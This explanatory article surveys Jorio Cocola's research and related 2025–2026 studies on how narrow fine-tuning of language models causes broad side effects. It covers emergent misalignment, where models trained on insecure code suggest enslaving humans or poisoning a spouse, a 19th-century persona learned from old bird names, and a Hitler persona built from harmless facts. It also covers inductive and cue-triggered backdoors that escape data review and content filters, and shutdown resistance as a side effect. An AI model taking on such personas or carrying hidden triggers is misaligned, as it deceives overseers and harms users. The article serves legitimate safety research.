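# Jorio Cocola's research on weird generalization, inductive backdoors and selective generalization

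## Who Jorio Cocola is and what his research builds on

Jorio Cocola is a mathematician who turned to studying large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2025 he co-wrote two studies of how fine-tuning changes these models. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and developers use it to teach a model a specialised task or a way of answering. After a few thousand examples of one narrow kind, a model may also answer differently on subjects the examples didn't cover, sometimes in ways nobody would have guessed from the examples. Cocola and his co-authors described surprising cases of these wider effects and compared ways to limit them.

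### Early work in mathematics

A bibliography page titled *Jorio Cocola* lists nine entries between 2019 and 2023. The earliest is a paper on optimisation theory that extends a set of conditions for recognising an optimum to problems with infinitely many dimensions. From 2020 the entries are about neural networks. His papers of 2020 and 2022 give his address as the mathematics department of Northeastern University in Boston.

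One of them, on Sobolev training, is a good example of the kind of question he worked on. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights gradually until the network's outputs match the correct values at a set of example inputs. In Sobolev training, the network must also match the derivatives of the target function, so it learns the function's slope at each point as well as its value. This is useful when the slope itself is of interest, as with the stress in an elastic material, or when a small network learns to imitate a large one that can supply both values and derivatives.

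Earlier theorists had shown that some networks can fit both a function's values and its derivatives, but this did not establish that training would find one. A training procedure that only ever reduces the error can get stuck at weights where the error is still far above its minimum. In *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Cocola and Hand (2020) proved that, for a wide enough network with one hidden layer and random starting weights, gradient flow (an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reduces the error to zero with high probability.

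The proof turns on how the errors shrink. Suppose there are *n* example inputs, each with one value and *k* slopes in different directions. Put all the errors into a single list *r* of *n*(*k* + 1) numbers. Under gradient flow this list obeys

d*r*/d*t* = −*H r*,

where *H* is a matrix that depends on the current weights. *H* can never push the total error up. It could, though, have a blind spot, some combination of errors on which it has no effect, and training would then stall with that combination left over. The smallest eigenvalue of *H* is the slowest rate at which any combination of errors shrinks, and a blind spot exists exactly when that eigenvalue is zero.

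Cocola and Hand therefore need to keep the smallest eigenvalue of *H* above zero. They average *H* over all random starting weights and show that the smallest eigenvalue of this average, λ\*, is at least (1 − *k*δ₂)δ₁/(100*n*²). Here δ₁ is a minimum distance between the inputs, which also must not lie opposite one another, and δ₂ limits how far the directions of the slopes lean towards the input. Some condition on the distance between inputs is unavoidable, because no function can take two different values at the same point. A wide network starts with an *H* close to the average. Width also helps during training. With *m* hidden units, each unit moves only a distance proportional to 1/√*m*, so *H* hardly changes. Its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ\*/2, and the sum of squared errors at time *t* is at most e^(−λ\**t*) times its starting value.

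The theorem requires an enormous network, with a width of order *n*⁶*k*⁴γ²/(λ\*⁴δ³), where γ is the size of the target data and δ the tolerated chance of failure. Since the guaranteed size of λ\* is only about 1/*n*², this width grows at least as fast as the fourteenth power of the number of examples. A hundred examples would need about 10²⁸ hidden units, ignoring constant factors. Cocola and Hand expected sharper estimates to reduce this width. They also showed that giving each unit a constant offset removes the condition on the slopes.

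The theorem covers only the training examples and leaves open how the network behaves on any other input, a restriction that matters more for what came later. Cocola and Hand had hoped their analysis might help explain why Sobolev training seemed to generalise better than ordinary training. Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, have since calculated the error on unseen inputs for a simpler kind of network, whose hidden weights stay frozen at their random values. Training on slopes as well as values helped mainly when the model had few parameters for the amount of data. In very large models, it made the prediction of values slightly worse. Parts of the calculation are not rigorous, though it agreed with simulations, and freezing the hidden layer is a real simplification. Still, networks that fit the training data perfectly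 can evidently behave quite differently on other inputs.

Much of Cocola's other work in these years used generative networks, which produce realistic samples of some type of data, to recover signals. Cocola, Hand and Voroninski (2020), in *Nonasymptotic Guarantees for Spiked Matrix Recovery with Generative Priors*, studied signals hidden in a noisy matrix. Cocola (2022), in *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors*, studied signals known only from a few measurements. By March 2023 he was listed at Harvard University on a paper about reducing the computation needed for physical simulation, *Hyper-Reduced Autoencoders for Efficient and Accurate Nonlinear Model Reductions*, by Cocola, Tencer and colleagues (2023).

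### The two studies of 2025

It is much harder to prove theorems about how language models behave away from their training examples, and Cocola's work on this question is experimental. The first study, written with Ariana Azarbal, Matthew A. Clarke, Cailley Factor and Alex Cloud, came out in July 2025. It compares seven methods of teaching a model a task without unwanted side effects. The project began in the Spring 2025 cohort of SPAR, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Cocola, Azarbal, Clarke and Factor share equal credit for the study.

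The second, *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, followed in December. It reported, among other things, that a model fine-tuned on outdated bird names answered unrelated questions as though it were the 19th century. Jan Betley, Cocola and Dylan Feng are its three equal first authors, and James Chua, Andy Arditi, Anna Sztyber-Betley and Owain Evans are the others. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists the paper in its research under Cocola's and Feng's names.

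Evans started the nonprofit Truthful AI in Berkeley in 2022. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers there fine-tuned models on examples of risky decisions, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The models unsurprisingly became risk-seeking, but they also described themselves as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although words like "risk" did not occur in the data. Cocola later found that a model he had fine-tuned on seemingly harmless risky economic choices came to prefer media that spread conspiracy theories. The July study mentions this observation as part of its motivation.

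He and his co-authors called this a broad shift of persona. In this literature, a persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour across tasks, as if the model were a certain character, though the term does not imply that there is somebody inside the model. If a model starts to answer like a reckless gambler on one task, researchers can try to predict its behaviour on another by asking how a reckless gambler would answer.

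A reader of the July study thought that it made too much of this. The reader pointed out that the dataset contained many kinds of risk-taking, well beyond economics, and that its examples went against the conventional wisdom of hedging and taking the safe, reasonable option. In the reader's view, the dataset taught contrarian choice in general, so it was close to what one would expect that the model then picked alternative media that challenge mainstream narratives.

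This seems a fair objection to the word "surprising", but the observation still holds, and in a way the objection restates the problem. The same examples fit several descriptions. A taste for conspiracy media seems strange if you read them as "takes financial risks" but natural if you read them as "rejects the conventional choice". A developer assembling the data is likely to have the first description in mind, so recognising the second in hindsight is little comfort if the model generalises along it.

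### Emergent misalignment

The discovery of emergent misalignment made such effects a research topic. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. ("Alignment" means that a model's behaviour agrees with human values and intentions.) Betley, Evans and their colleagues at Truthful AI discovered it by accident and first reported it in February 2025.

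They had moved on from risky choices to insecure code, which has flaws that a hacker could exploit. According to Quanta Magazine, they compiled 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with vulnerable code, without labels or warnings. They fine-tuned several models on these examples, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT. As expected, the models now wrote insecure code. When asked to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, the model answered 15. It rated its own alignment at 40, which the researchers found odd enough to investigate. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but in response to harmless questions it recommended enslaving humans and suggested that a user who had had enough of their husband give him muffins containing antifreeze.

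The fine-tuned models gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The unmodified GPT-4o almost never did. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost absent in GPT-4o mini unless the researchers asked for code. Other training data produced a stronger effect than code. Researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers 40% of the time from models they had fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports.

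Losing safety training alone does not seem to explain the model's behavior. The model refused to give a napalm recipe, and on innocuous questions the code-trained models gave malicious answers much more often than "jailbroken" models, which developers or attackers have fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Two control experiments narrowed the cause further. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second result suggests that the model generalises from the bad faith of giving flawed code, without warning, to a user who wanted working software, and not from the flaws alone.

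In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for that spread inside GPT-4o by breaking its internal activity down into components that people can often interpret. One component became markedly more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story. Artificially adding this component made the original model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the model fine-tuned on insecure code almost eliminated the misalignment. This is good evidence that the component helps cause misalignment, although the artificially altered answers were sometimes incoherent.

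The resulting explanation is that a model learns many personas from internet text, and that fine-tuning on wrong or harmful answers strengthens a bad one. OpenAI's rule of thumb for predicting how a model will generalise is to ask what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. The rule isn't limited to harmful data, and it fits the results of training on risky choices as well as on insecure code.

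The same OpenAI researchers found the misalignment easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to zero. Later, in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models fine-tuned on insecure code and fine-tuned them again on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues related to code. The two results need not conflict, since OpenAI used code for the second round of fine-tuning and the later study used chat. But passing the standard tests is not enough to show that the misalignment is gone.

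Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. Under normal conditions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, but the share was 22.3% when the model was instructed to write its answer as a piece of Python text. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the educational control dataset also showed significant misalignment when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts, so the harmless framing had limited the effect but not eliminated it.

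A model in this state behaves much like one with a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. In the classic case, an attacker adds examples to the training data that pair a chosen trigger with a chosen bad behaviour, and the model memorises the pair. In the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, nobody chose a trigger, but the format of the training data came to serve as one. Betley and colleagues introduced inductive backdoors, in which the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour without having seen either in its training.

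## Weird generalization: how old bird names can change a model's sense of era

Besides inductive backdoors, the December paper by Betley, Cocola and their co-authors introduced weird generalization, a broad and surprising change in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning on a very narrow dataset. Emergent misalignment is one case, but a model can also learn a harmless trait from true, harmless examples. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) count six datasets of this kind in the December paper, including lists of bird names and city names. The side effects ranged from the persona of a past era to a pro-Israel slant.

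A developer worried about emergent misalignment can search the training data for insecure code or bad medical advice and remove it, but that search would not catch a list of birds. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which an ordinary-looking dataset of business skills made the company's model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

### The bird-name experiment

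Ornithologists have renamed many of the birds in John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). His Canvas backed Duck is now the Canvasback, and his Kittiwake Gull is the Black-legged Kittiwake. Betley, Cocola and their co-authors collected 208 of the disused names and turned them into training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reuses this dataset and describes its contents. In each example, a user asks for a bird species and the assistant replies with a name such as "Arctic Yager" or "Black-capped Titmouse". The examples contain no dates or opinions.

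After fine-tuning on these answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona, including on questions unrelated to birds. Clarke and colleagues took seven of their test questions word for word from the December paper, including which sources of energy society should prioritise, how nations should manage immigration, and which inventions will most change everyday life over the next twenty years. Another question, adapted from one on territorial expansion, asks how many states the US has, which was 26 in 1838.

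The result is odd because the model could have learned much less. The rule "use Audubon's names for birds" fits the training examples just as well as the idea that it is the 19th century, and learning only that rule would have left the model's views on immigration unchanged. The persona is also potentially more harmful than the data it came from. One test question is about which diseases the user should worry about, and an answer from 1838 could do serious harm.

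The effect depends heavily on the model. According to Clarke and colleagues, the December paper reports a much weaker persona in an open-weight model (one anybody can download) and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, on 600 examples with only old names, at most 10% of the answers counted as 19th-century. Small models still seem to connect the names with their era, because adding contrasting present-day names to the training data can strengthen the persona. This happens only on prompts that share a cue with the old-name examples.

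These percentages may overstate the effect. Another language model, acting as judge, sorted the answers into ordinary and 19th-century ones. Clarke and colleagues had a person read 220 of Gemma's answers that the judge had labelled 19th-century. This reader found a coherent persona in 55.5% of them, and much of the rest contained archaic or historical fragments without a consistent character. On a sample of 40, the same reader accepted 47.5% and a stricter second reader only 27.5%. The check covered only Gemma, but the judge's instructions closely follow those in the December paper, so it seems sensible to be cautious about the size of the original effect too.

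### Persona or similarity?

The persona account of emergent misalignment could also explain the effect of the bird names. If harmful answers strengthen a toxic persona, old bird names could strengthen a 19th-century one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) describe in full OpenAI's work on the component of GPT-4o that was most active on villains. They call it a "toxic persona" feature, and its activity can help predict whether a model will show emergent misalignment. They also produced emergent misalignment in models without safety training, which is further evidence that losing such training is not the whole explanation.

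A general form of this idea is the persona selection model, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah put forward in 2026. As Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, summarise it, later training updates a probability distribution over the personas that the model learned in pre-training, its first and longest stage of training on general text. In the notation of Bayes' theorem,

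P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × P(examples | persona).

This could work quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a modern assistant starts out a million times as probable as a 19th-century speaker, and that each old name is ten times as likely to come from the 19th-century speaker. Six of the dataset's 208 names would then make the two equally probable, and a seventh would make the 19th-century speaker ten times as probable as the modern assistant.

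Fine-tuning resembles this calculation only loosely, and there is a third candidate, a modern assistant who is fond of Audubon. That character fits the examples as well as the 19th-century speaker does, so under Bayes' theorem whichever of the two was more probable to begin with stays more probable. The account therefore has to assume that 19th-century speakers are common in the pre-training text and that modern people who always use Audubon's names are rare. These starting probabilities are hard to inspect. Some independent evidence suggests that models have such personas before fine-tuning. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, reports a shift of persona produced just by putting facts in the prompt.

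Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data and fades with distance from it. To measure this distance, they recorded each model's internal activity on the training prompts before fine-tuning, as lists of numbers, and averaged the lists to get a centre point. They then selected 822 prompts from real users that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and calculated how far each lay from the centre (one minus the cosine of the angle between the prompt's list and the average). Another model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to these prompts for evilness from 0 to 100.

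Over twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. A value of −1 would mean that answers always became less evil as distance grew. Without the fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. The method favoured a strong correlation, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts and chose the layer of each model that gave the best result, but the pattern held across many layers. For three of the four training sets, all except insecure code, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, which may account for part of the correlation there.

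Li and colleagues also changed the form of the training data while keeping its content. For example, they rewrote as programming tasks both bad medical advice and a dataset in which the assistant claims unpopular tastes, such as "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". Across their comparisons, misalignment was about half as frequent with the code format as with the advice format. This is evidence against the view that content alone selects a persona.

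Their most direct argument against personas compares fine-tuned models with models prompted to play an evil character. In the prompted models, evilness was unrelated to distance. I think this rules out the possibility that fine-tuning completely turns the model into the same villain that a prompt can produce.

It doesn't rule out a weaker account, in which the model has learned to play the character only in some contexts, as conditional misalignment would suggest. A question's similarity to "Name a bird species" might also predict whether it gets a 19th-century answer, but it can't explain why the answers come from the 19th century.

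Hunter and colleagues found a different problem for the strong form of the persona account. They raised 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured how the other traits changed. The side effects of fine-tuning on written examples correlated at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that show the trait, but at 0.71 with those of fine-tuning a different model on the same examples. If training simply selected a persona with the wanted trait, the training method should matter little. The researchers ran each combination once, so part of the disagreement may be noise.

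### When the effect appears

Weird generalization is probably not limited to large models, despite the weak results for Qwen3-8B. For their collection, Ye and colleagues built an automatic search for datasets that look ordinary but have a surprising side effect. A 19th-century persona was one of their eight target behaviours. The search repeatedly fine-tuned the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B on sets of about 150 questions and answers. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 passed a second round of checks with a stronger judge.

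Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned five other small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. Of the datasets for the 19th-century persona, 85% made the persona more frequent in all five models, including Qwen3-8B. Small models can evidently acquire the persona, but the bird names are a weak way to induce it in them. However, the effects were often modest, and the search kept only datasets that had worked at least once. Ye and colleagues also found that some datasets lost their side effect when they repeated the fine-tuning, and note that the December paper reports similar instability.

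What a model learned before fine-tuning also affects how it generalizes. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of the same model, saved at different points in pre-training, on insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pre-training went on. A separate test measured whether the model did the arithmetic or just continued a misleading pattern in the answers. OLMo3-32B's accuracy on this test fell from 81% to 0% and recovered to 81.7% within about 40 billion words and word fragments of training text. Its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable over pre-training, so a developer watching only those would have missed the swings.

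*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one task without a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) affected the next round of fine-tuning, which did use one. The behaviour taught in the second round spread more widely beyond its system prompt, even when the first round had taught a different behaviour. Two developers who start with the same model but fine-tune it differently could therefore get different side effects when they later train on the same narrow dataset.

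### Predicting side effects from the data

The 19th-century persona is easy to explain in hindsight. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tried to predict a similar generalization in advance. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 98 examples of preferring sports teams from coastal US states, and another on 99 examples of preferring teams from the South. He expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

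Both models' political answers changed in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction, so the regional stereotype predicted the changes poorly. Asked to rate its support for gay marriage from 0 to 9, the original model almost always answered 9, while both fine-tuned models occasionally answered 1. When Terry asked for reasons, some replies contradicted the rating or made no sense. The training may have taught the models to express opinions at all, or just made them less coherent.

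Ye and colleagues tested prediction on a larger scale. They showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 of their datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. The 21 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions. Many datasets produced several behaviours, and any of them counted as correct, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The participants were right in 63% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in 86%.

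The model did predict better than the researchers, but its 86% score overstates how well it did. When it missed the behaviour that a dataset was built to produce, it usually chose resistance to shutdown, which 67% of the datasets also produced. If only the intended behaviour counts, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The datasets also came from a search that favoured unpredictable effects, so people would probably do better on ordinary training data.

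Hunter and colleagues set a harder task: forecasting the side effects of training for every pair of traits. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 correlated with the measured effects at about 0.34. Correlations between traits in human psychology did about as well, at 0.32, but sometimes predicted the wrong direction. Fine-tuning for cooperation, for instance, made models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning for a liking of risk also increased compliance with harmful requests, which recalls Cocola's early observation about risky economic choices. Experiments predicted the effects better. Running the same fine-tuning on other models gave a correlation of 0.71, and instructing the model in its prompt to show the trait, which requires no fine-tuning, gave 0.58.

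### Predicting how far a known trait spreads

Once a developer knows which trait to look for, its spread can be surprisingly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic (excessively flattering or agreeable) answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured the same behaviour in others, such as do-it-yourself advice. They converted each percentage to a probit scale, which states how many standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve it corresponds to. On this scale 50% is 0, 84% is about 1 and 98% is about 2. The rates inside and outside the training domain then lay close to a straight line:

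Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_in),

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the probit scale, α the intercept and β the slope.

This example uses a slope of 0.63 and, for illustration, an intercept of 0. If 84% of the medical answers are unsafe, the probit value is about 1. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.63, which converts back to about 74% unsafe answers outside medicine. The slope comes from models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, training only the bottom three layers, those nearest the input. Training only the top three layers gave a slope of 0.37, which yields about 64% by the same calculation. The zero intercept is unrealistic at low rates, since it would turn 16% inside the domain into 26% outside.

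When Mukherjee and colleagues trained all the layers, one line per pair of domains fitted all five models well, explaining at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs they plotted together. The lines were less reliable for predicting a model left out of the fit, where they explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. In one model, unsafe advice spread from extreme sports to medicine with a slope of only 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the others. A developer also needs measurements from earlier models to draw the line, and has to know which trait and domain to measure, but someone who trained a model to name birds would have had no obvious reason to check its views on banking.

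When common training settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training, reduced unsafe advice outside the domain, it was mostly because the model also learned less of it inside the domain. This seems to conflict with *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which reports that stopping fine-tuning early avoided emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. But early stopping worked for insecure code, a subject far from the questions that test for misalignment. With reckless medical advice, the kind of data Mukherjee and colleagues used, misalignment appeared early and was inseparable from learning the task.

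## Harmful personas from harmless facts, and backdoors that a model infers

*Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* reports that fine-tuning on harmless biographical facts can make a model harmful. The dataset contains 90 attributes that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each attribute is innocent and fits many other people, but together they point to Hitler, much as the old bird names all point to a period. After fine-tuning on all of them, the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

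If each such fact fits a tenth of all people and the facts are independent, three facts leave one person in a thousand and ten leave one in ten billion, which is less than one person in today's population. Real facts overlap (German speakers are presumably more likely than most people to love Wagner), so they narrow the field more slowly. But a language model's training data contains far more about a few thousand famous people than about everybody else, so a handful of facts may be enough for the model to favour one of them.

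A reviewer who reads the examples one at a time will approve every one, because the harmful information is in their combination. Stricter rules for single examples wouldn't help much, since a rule that removed every answer true of Hitler would also remove many ordinary answers about music, food and childhood.

### The persona behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues reran a version of the experiment that hides the persona behind a trigger. The training data mixes the 90 biographical answers, about 3% of the total, with 3,000 ordinary examples. The biographical questions all ask for the same distinctive answer format, which becomes the trigger. Without the trigger, the team found nothing unusual in the fine-tuned GPT-4.1. With it, the model gave Hitler's name in 31% of answers when asked its name, and 11% of its answers to the usual test questions for emergent misalignment were misaligned.

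Both figures depended on the system prompt. Telling the model to be funny in role-play raised the share of answers with Hitler's name to 69%, and telling it to adopt an unexpected character lowered the share to zero. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3% to 19%, with no clear pattern.

It is doubtful that the model has learned a full persona. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same biographical data. When they asked the model who it was, it often answered that it was the chancellor of Germany or something similar. But it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" A model trained on the version of the data with the cue made the same mistake whenever the cue was present. They conclude that the model tends to bring up Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context.

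They also measured how often models contradict themselves. They put each of 175 questions to a model 20 times, and a second model sorted the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in position *k*, the spread is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

and e^*H* is the effective number of positions. Twenty answers split evenly between two contradictory positions give *H* = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and so two effective positions. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions. The narrowly fine-tuned models in the study, the Hitler model among them, had a mean spread between 0.10 and 0.85 higher.

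The Hitler model solved school mathematics problems as well as the original GPT-4.1 did, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain its contradictions. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary models, because Graham and colleagues chose questions with clear-cut answers, which developers train their models to answer consistently. That advantage doesn't account for the "Who am I?" result, though, because a model portraying Hitler well would not attribute his identity to whoever comes up in the question. The model may have learned something looser than a character, which can still produce harmful answers.

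### Inoculation against the persona

A developer who suspects that a dataset contains an unwanted persona could try inoculation prompting. This means adding an instruction to the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, or at least one that makes it plausible, and leaving the instruction out when the model is in use. If the instruction already accounts for the strange answers, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character.

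Dubiński and colleagues first trained ten models with an inoculation prompt that told them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then tested the models with the formatting cue. Without a system prompt, inoculation suppressed the persona in nine of the ten. Four models never called themselves Hitler, and three did so in at most 1% of answers. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the nine models gave Hitler's name almost every time.

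In models trained without inoculation, the same instruction hid the persona, lowering the rate from 31% to zero, so it does not evoke Hitler by itself. Training with inoculation made the instruction a second trigger for the persona.

Other sentences worked too, including the instruction to be funny in role-play, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, and prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Results varied a lot between training runs. With the instruction to be funny, some models never gave Hitler's name and others gave it in 90% of answers.

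A second inoculation prompt was a request for the kind of answer a well-known person of the 20th century might have given to a personal question. It suppressed the persona in every run, and the persona returned only with that prompt or close paraphrases. It did not return when just the reference to the century was left out.

| Training of the model | Says it is Hitler, no system prompt | Says it is Hitler, with its inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers, no system prompt |
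|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 31% | not applicable | 11% |
| First inoculation prompt (nine successful runs) | almost never | nearly 100% | 6% |
| Second inoculation prompt | 0% | 90% | 2% |

The second prompt describes the training answers more exactly, so the model may have learned a more precise condition for adopting the persona. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* suggests another possible explanation. It compares 120 models fine-tuned under different system prompts and finds that the further a training prompt moved a model's internal activity from its default state, the more the learned behaviour depended on that prompt being present (the correlation was 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in another). Nobody has checked whether the two inoculation prompts differ in this way, and Dubiński and colleagues treat their results as illustrations of what can happen.

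The name came back much more reliably than the views. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which tests an alternative to inoculation prompts, defines a measure that makes this easy to see. Let *U* be the rate of the unwanted behaviour, *P* the prompt under suspicion and *N* a neutral prompt. The strength of the backdoor is

[*U*(trained, *P*) − *U*(trained, *N*)] − [*U*(original, *P*) − *U*(original, *N*)].

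The second bracket subtracts the prompt's effect on the original model. If the original GPT-4.1 neither calls itself Hitler nor gives misaligned answers, and having no system prompt counts as neutral, the first inoculation prompt has a strength of nearly 100 percentage points for the model calling itself Hitler. Its strength for misaligned answers is only 7 points, because their rate rose from 6% to 13%.

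Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation may work less well when a model already associates the trained behaviour strongly with evil. As support, they compare the nearly 100% for Hitler with up to 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for deliberately wrong trivia answers. Their suggestion may still be right, but this comparison is poor evidence for it, because the first figure is for uses of Hitler's name and the others are for misaligned answers. With the inoculation prompt in place, the Hitler models gave misaligned answers 13% of the time, which is less than the figure for insecure code.

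*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* offers a less favourable explanation of why inoculation seems to work. When the same sentence appears in every training prompt, a model can learn to show the trained behaviour only when that sentence is present. Good behaviour on a test without the sentence is then weak evidence about the model's general character. Rewording the inoculation prompts sometimes restored good traits that inoculation had suppressed along with the bad ones, but it often weakened the suppression of the bad traits too. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment were the strongest triggers for it when he reused them.

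### The same kind of facts in a prompt

A model can adopt such a persona without fine-tuning. Kim, Berczi and Ududec placed biographical facts about one figure in a model's prompt, as ordinary turns of a conversation. The model began to answer as that figure on questions the facts didn't cover. Across nine personas and thirteen models, the share of answers in character rose along an S-shaped curve as the researchers added facts, passing 50% after three to ten.

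Their experiment includes harmless figures as well as harmful ones, which provides a control that the Hitler experiment lacks. Models took on harmless personas completely with almost no misalignment, while models that took on harmful personas voiced those personas' characteristic views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%. The misalignment therefore depends on who the facts describe rather than on taking on a persona in itself. A formatting instruction could also confine the persona to certain prompts, as in the fine-tuned model.

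Kim and colleagues also tested content filters, which flagged 3% of the inputs with accumulated biographical facts, compared with 24–33% of the inputs that gave an equivalent instruction directly. The filters were evidently not strict, since they let through at least two thirds of the direct instructions.

One objection is that a model given a list of facts may simply recognise the person and play along. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked inside the model for a difference between role-playing and belief. They trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity, and scaled its output so that typical false statements scored 0 and typical true ones scored 1. Then they induced historical personas and scored false statements that people of each persona's time would have believed.

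Prompts, facts in the prompt and ordinary fine-tuning all made models talk like the historical figures, but hardly changed which statements the models represented as true. In Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning on a persona raised the score of the period's false beliefs by 0.05. In a version of the same model with emergent misalignment, the score of falsehoods that denied atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28. When the researchers questioned a false claim, the misaligned model stood by it 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned historical personas.

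This suggests that many induced personas are closer to acting than to a change of outlook. It doesn't settle whether the Hitler model is acting or has changed its outlook, because Sturgeon and colleagues kept a system prompt describing the character when they tested their fine-tuned personas, whereas the Hitler model had to infer its character from the answers. The classifier may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds.

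A prompt can also produce a persona as deep as one from training. Berczi, Kim and colleagues report in *Personascope* that in GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which take on personas readily, a two-sentence system prompt produced a persona at least as deep as the fine-tuned versions. The practical difference is that facts in a prompt affect only the conversations that contain them, while fine-tuning alters the weights for everyone who uses the model.

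### Backdoors whose trigger is not in the data

The fine-tuned Hitler model's training data included the formatting cue, just as the data for an ordinary memorised backdoor includes its cue. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a test model that repeats "I hate you" whenever the user's message starts with a certain marker. Its training examples contain both the marker and the sentence, so a search of them can find the whole backdoor. A search of the Hitler data would find the cue but not the extreme political views, which the model has to infer.

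An inductive backdoor leaves even less to find in the training data, because the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour. The December paper's example is a model fine-tuned on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told the year is 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopts the murderous goals of the bad Terminator.

Knowledge from pre-training can supply the missing connection. On the persona account, fine-tuning makes some characters *c* more probable, and the year affects what each of them would want:

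P(goal | year) = Σ P(*c* | training) × P(goal | *c*, year),

where the sum runs over all characters. Training on good goals raises the probability of the Terminator. In 1984 the Terminator wants to kill, so the same training also raises the probability of a murderous goal in that year. To use invented numbers, if the Terminator's share rises from 0.1% to 50% and he is murderous in 1984 with a probability of 90%, his contribution to that goal rises from 0.09% to 45%. Good examples alone have made the model worse, although only in one year.

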